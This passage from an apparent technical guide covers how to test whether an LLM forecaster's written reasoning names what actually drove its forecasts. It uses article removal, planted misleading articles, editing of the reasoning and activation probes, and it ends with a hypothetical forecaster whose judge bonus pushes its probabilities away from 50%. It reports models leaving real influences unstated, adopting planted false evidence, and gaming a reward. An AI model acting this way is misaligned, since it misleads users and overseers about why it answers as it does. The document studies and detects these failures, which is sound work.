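### Remove or plant evidence

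The checks so far concern the probability. To find out whether the stated reasons influenced it, the designer has to change the evidence and see what changes in the forecast, because a citation audit can't show this.

Sarfati and colleagues tested Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a language model trained for forecasting, on questions such as where a court hearing would take place. The model gave an answer, its confidence in that answer and its reasoning. The researchers removed one article at a time from the prompt and averaged the stated confidence over three attempts. Of 1,303 removals, 460 changed the average confidence by more than five points. In 107 of those 460 (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it did between repeated runs on the original prompt.

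Some of those 460 changes may be noise. If single answers varied by eight points, as they did for the Opus agent, the averages of three attempts would differ by more than five points about 44% of the time, even with no article removed. The reasoning probably wouldn't change in those cases, so the 23% may overstate the problem. With twenty attempts per prompt, chance would produce a difference that large only about 5% of the time. The researchers also measured changes in reasoning by how similar the text was, which could miss a change to one important sentence.

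In a second test, the forecaster also received an article that another model had written to mislead it. On 81.2% of 489 questions, it adopted the false evidence and cited it. On 14.7%, it mentioned the article but resisted it. On only 12 questions, or 2.9% of those where the article swayed it, the forecaster adopted the evidence without mentioning the article in any of its three attempts. Among individual answers that the article swayed, 3.8% didn't mention it.

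Sarfati and colleagues warn against comparing 2.9% directly with 23%, because the two rates have different denominators. The tests also differ because a planted article that contradicts everything else is conspicuous, whereas a real article may shift a forecast slightly alongside four others. A designer who ran only the planting test would conclude that this forecaster's reasoning was almost completely open. The test did expose another weakness. The forecaster believed nearly any plausible article, and a citation bonus would reward it for citing one.

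### When the forecast comes before the reasoning

Sarfati and colleagues also forced a larger, 32-billion-parameter version of the forecaster to answer immediately by inserting an empty reasoning section into its output. On 67% of the main test questions, its answer matched the one it gave most often after reasoning. Its confidence was also nearly the same, with a correlation of 0.90 across questions. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 points.

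If a forecast is mostly fixed before the reasoning starts, a bonus for the reasoning mostly rewards an explanation written afterwards. That explanation may still correctly identify which articles mattered, since the model has already read them. But rewarding better text gives the model no particular reason to name the article that changed its forecast.

The result may not extend to agents that search. This forecaster received its articles in the prompt, whereas a searching agent's early reasoning determines what it looks for and therefore what it knows when it answers. A designer could test such an agent by giving it one fixed set of search results and asking for a forecast with and without further reasoning.

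The designer can also edit the reasoning. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) proposes that if reasoning leads to an answer, changing the reasoning should change the answer. For the unemployment forecast, the designer could replace "the July figure jumped" with "the July figure fell" in the rationale and have the model continue from there. If the forecast stays at 62%, it probably didn't depend on that sentence.

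None of these tests is definitive. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) notes that nobody has a direct record of a model's underlying reasoning to compare with what it writes, so every current measure is a proxy. The paper recommends using several measures together.

A bonus also can't explain the missing reasons in Sarfati and colleagues' study, because the prompt they reproduce describes a reward based on the Brier score and none for the explanation. Xu and colleagues warn that rewarding a single realised outcome can itself teach a model to rationalise outcomes. A designer therefore has to run the removal test on a version without the bonus before concluding that the bonus is the cause. Detecting a rise from 23% to 33% would take about 310 influential removals for each version. If 35% of removals are influential,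 as they were here, that means removing nearly 900 articles per version.

A designer who wants to reward a forecaster for giving its true reasons can apply the earlier audit of influential factors to articles. The designer removes articles at random and scores the forecaster's predictions of how much each removal would change its probability.

### Read the model's internal state

A developer with access to a forecaster's internal activations can train a probe, a small classifier that takes those activations as input and doesn't change the forecaster. Sarfati and colleagues trained one to predict whether the forecaster's answer would be right. The probe's calibration error was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the forecaster's stated confidence. When the stated confidence was 93%, the forecaster was right 70% of the time.

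The probe was no better than stated confidence at ranking answers from least to most likely to be right. Its probabilities were better calibrated, but ordinary recalibration of stated confidence might achieve much of the same improvement. In the researchers' separate test on mathematics, which used a model trained to report its confidence, recalibrated stated confidence was slightly better calibrated than a probe. The forecasting probe also became less reliable on questions from another news source, with a calibration error of 0.140, though stated confidence did worse at 0.178.

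Probes may be more useful for finding influences that the reasoning leaves out. When the researchers removed or planted articles, changes in the probe correlated at 0.57 with changes in stated confidence. For changes in the reasoning text, measured on the removals alone, the correlation was 0.22. In the 107 cases where the reasoning stayed the same, the probe moved in the same direction as the forecast 78.5% of the time. A probe can show that something changed inside the model, but not which fact caused the change.

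The developer should keep the probe out of the reward. Sarfati and colleagues leave open whether training a model to match its probe would sharpen or degrade the signal the probe reads. If the signal degraded, the probe would no longer work as a check.

### Diagnosing an invented forecaster

In a hypothetical example, a developer trains a forecaster on the Brier reward plus 0.1 times a judge's grade, which ranges from 0 to 1. The judge sees the probability and the rationale. Customers complain that the forecaster almost never reports a probability between 40% and 60%.

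The developer trains four models with the bonus and four without, using an algorithm that doesn't divide rewards by their spread. All eight forecast 200 questions from the same articles. The models trained with the bonus report probabilities that are on average six percentage points further from 50%. The averages of models trained on the same reward differ by only about one point, so the six-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

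Under the Brier reward, a six-point distortion at this weight implies that the judge's grade rises by 0.12 for every ten points the forecast moves away from 50%. The developer tests this by having a model write the best record it can for each of several probabilities on each question. Grades average 0.55 at 60% and 0.79 at 80%, a rise of 0.24 over twenty points, as predicted.

Next the developer looks at 600 resolved questions. The outcomes the forecaster favoured happened 73% of the time, but it gave them an average probability of 78%. The five-point gap has a 95% interval from about one to nine, so it is consistent with the six-point shift. The gap is seven points among records with high grades and three among those with low grades, but that difference could easily be chance, so the developer draws no conclusion from it.

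The removal test gives a different result. In 300 influential removals per version, the reasoning stays the same 26% of the time with the bonus and 24% without it. The interval for the difference runs from −5 to 9 percentage points, so the bonus may have made the reasoning somewhat less faithful, but most of the unfaithfulness was present without it.

The developer hides the probability from the judge, asks for arguments for both sides and trains four new models. Their forecasts are one percentage point further from 50% than those of the models without a bonus, a difference too small to distinguish from chance with four runs. Customers start to see forecasts of 45% and 55% again. The developer still can't tell customers that the rationale names everything that influenced the forecast, because even the models without a bonus left some influences out.
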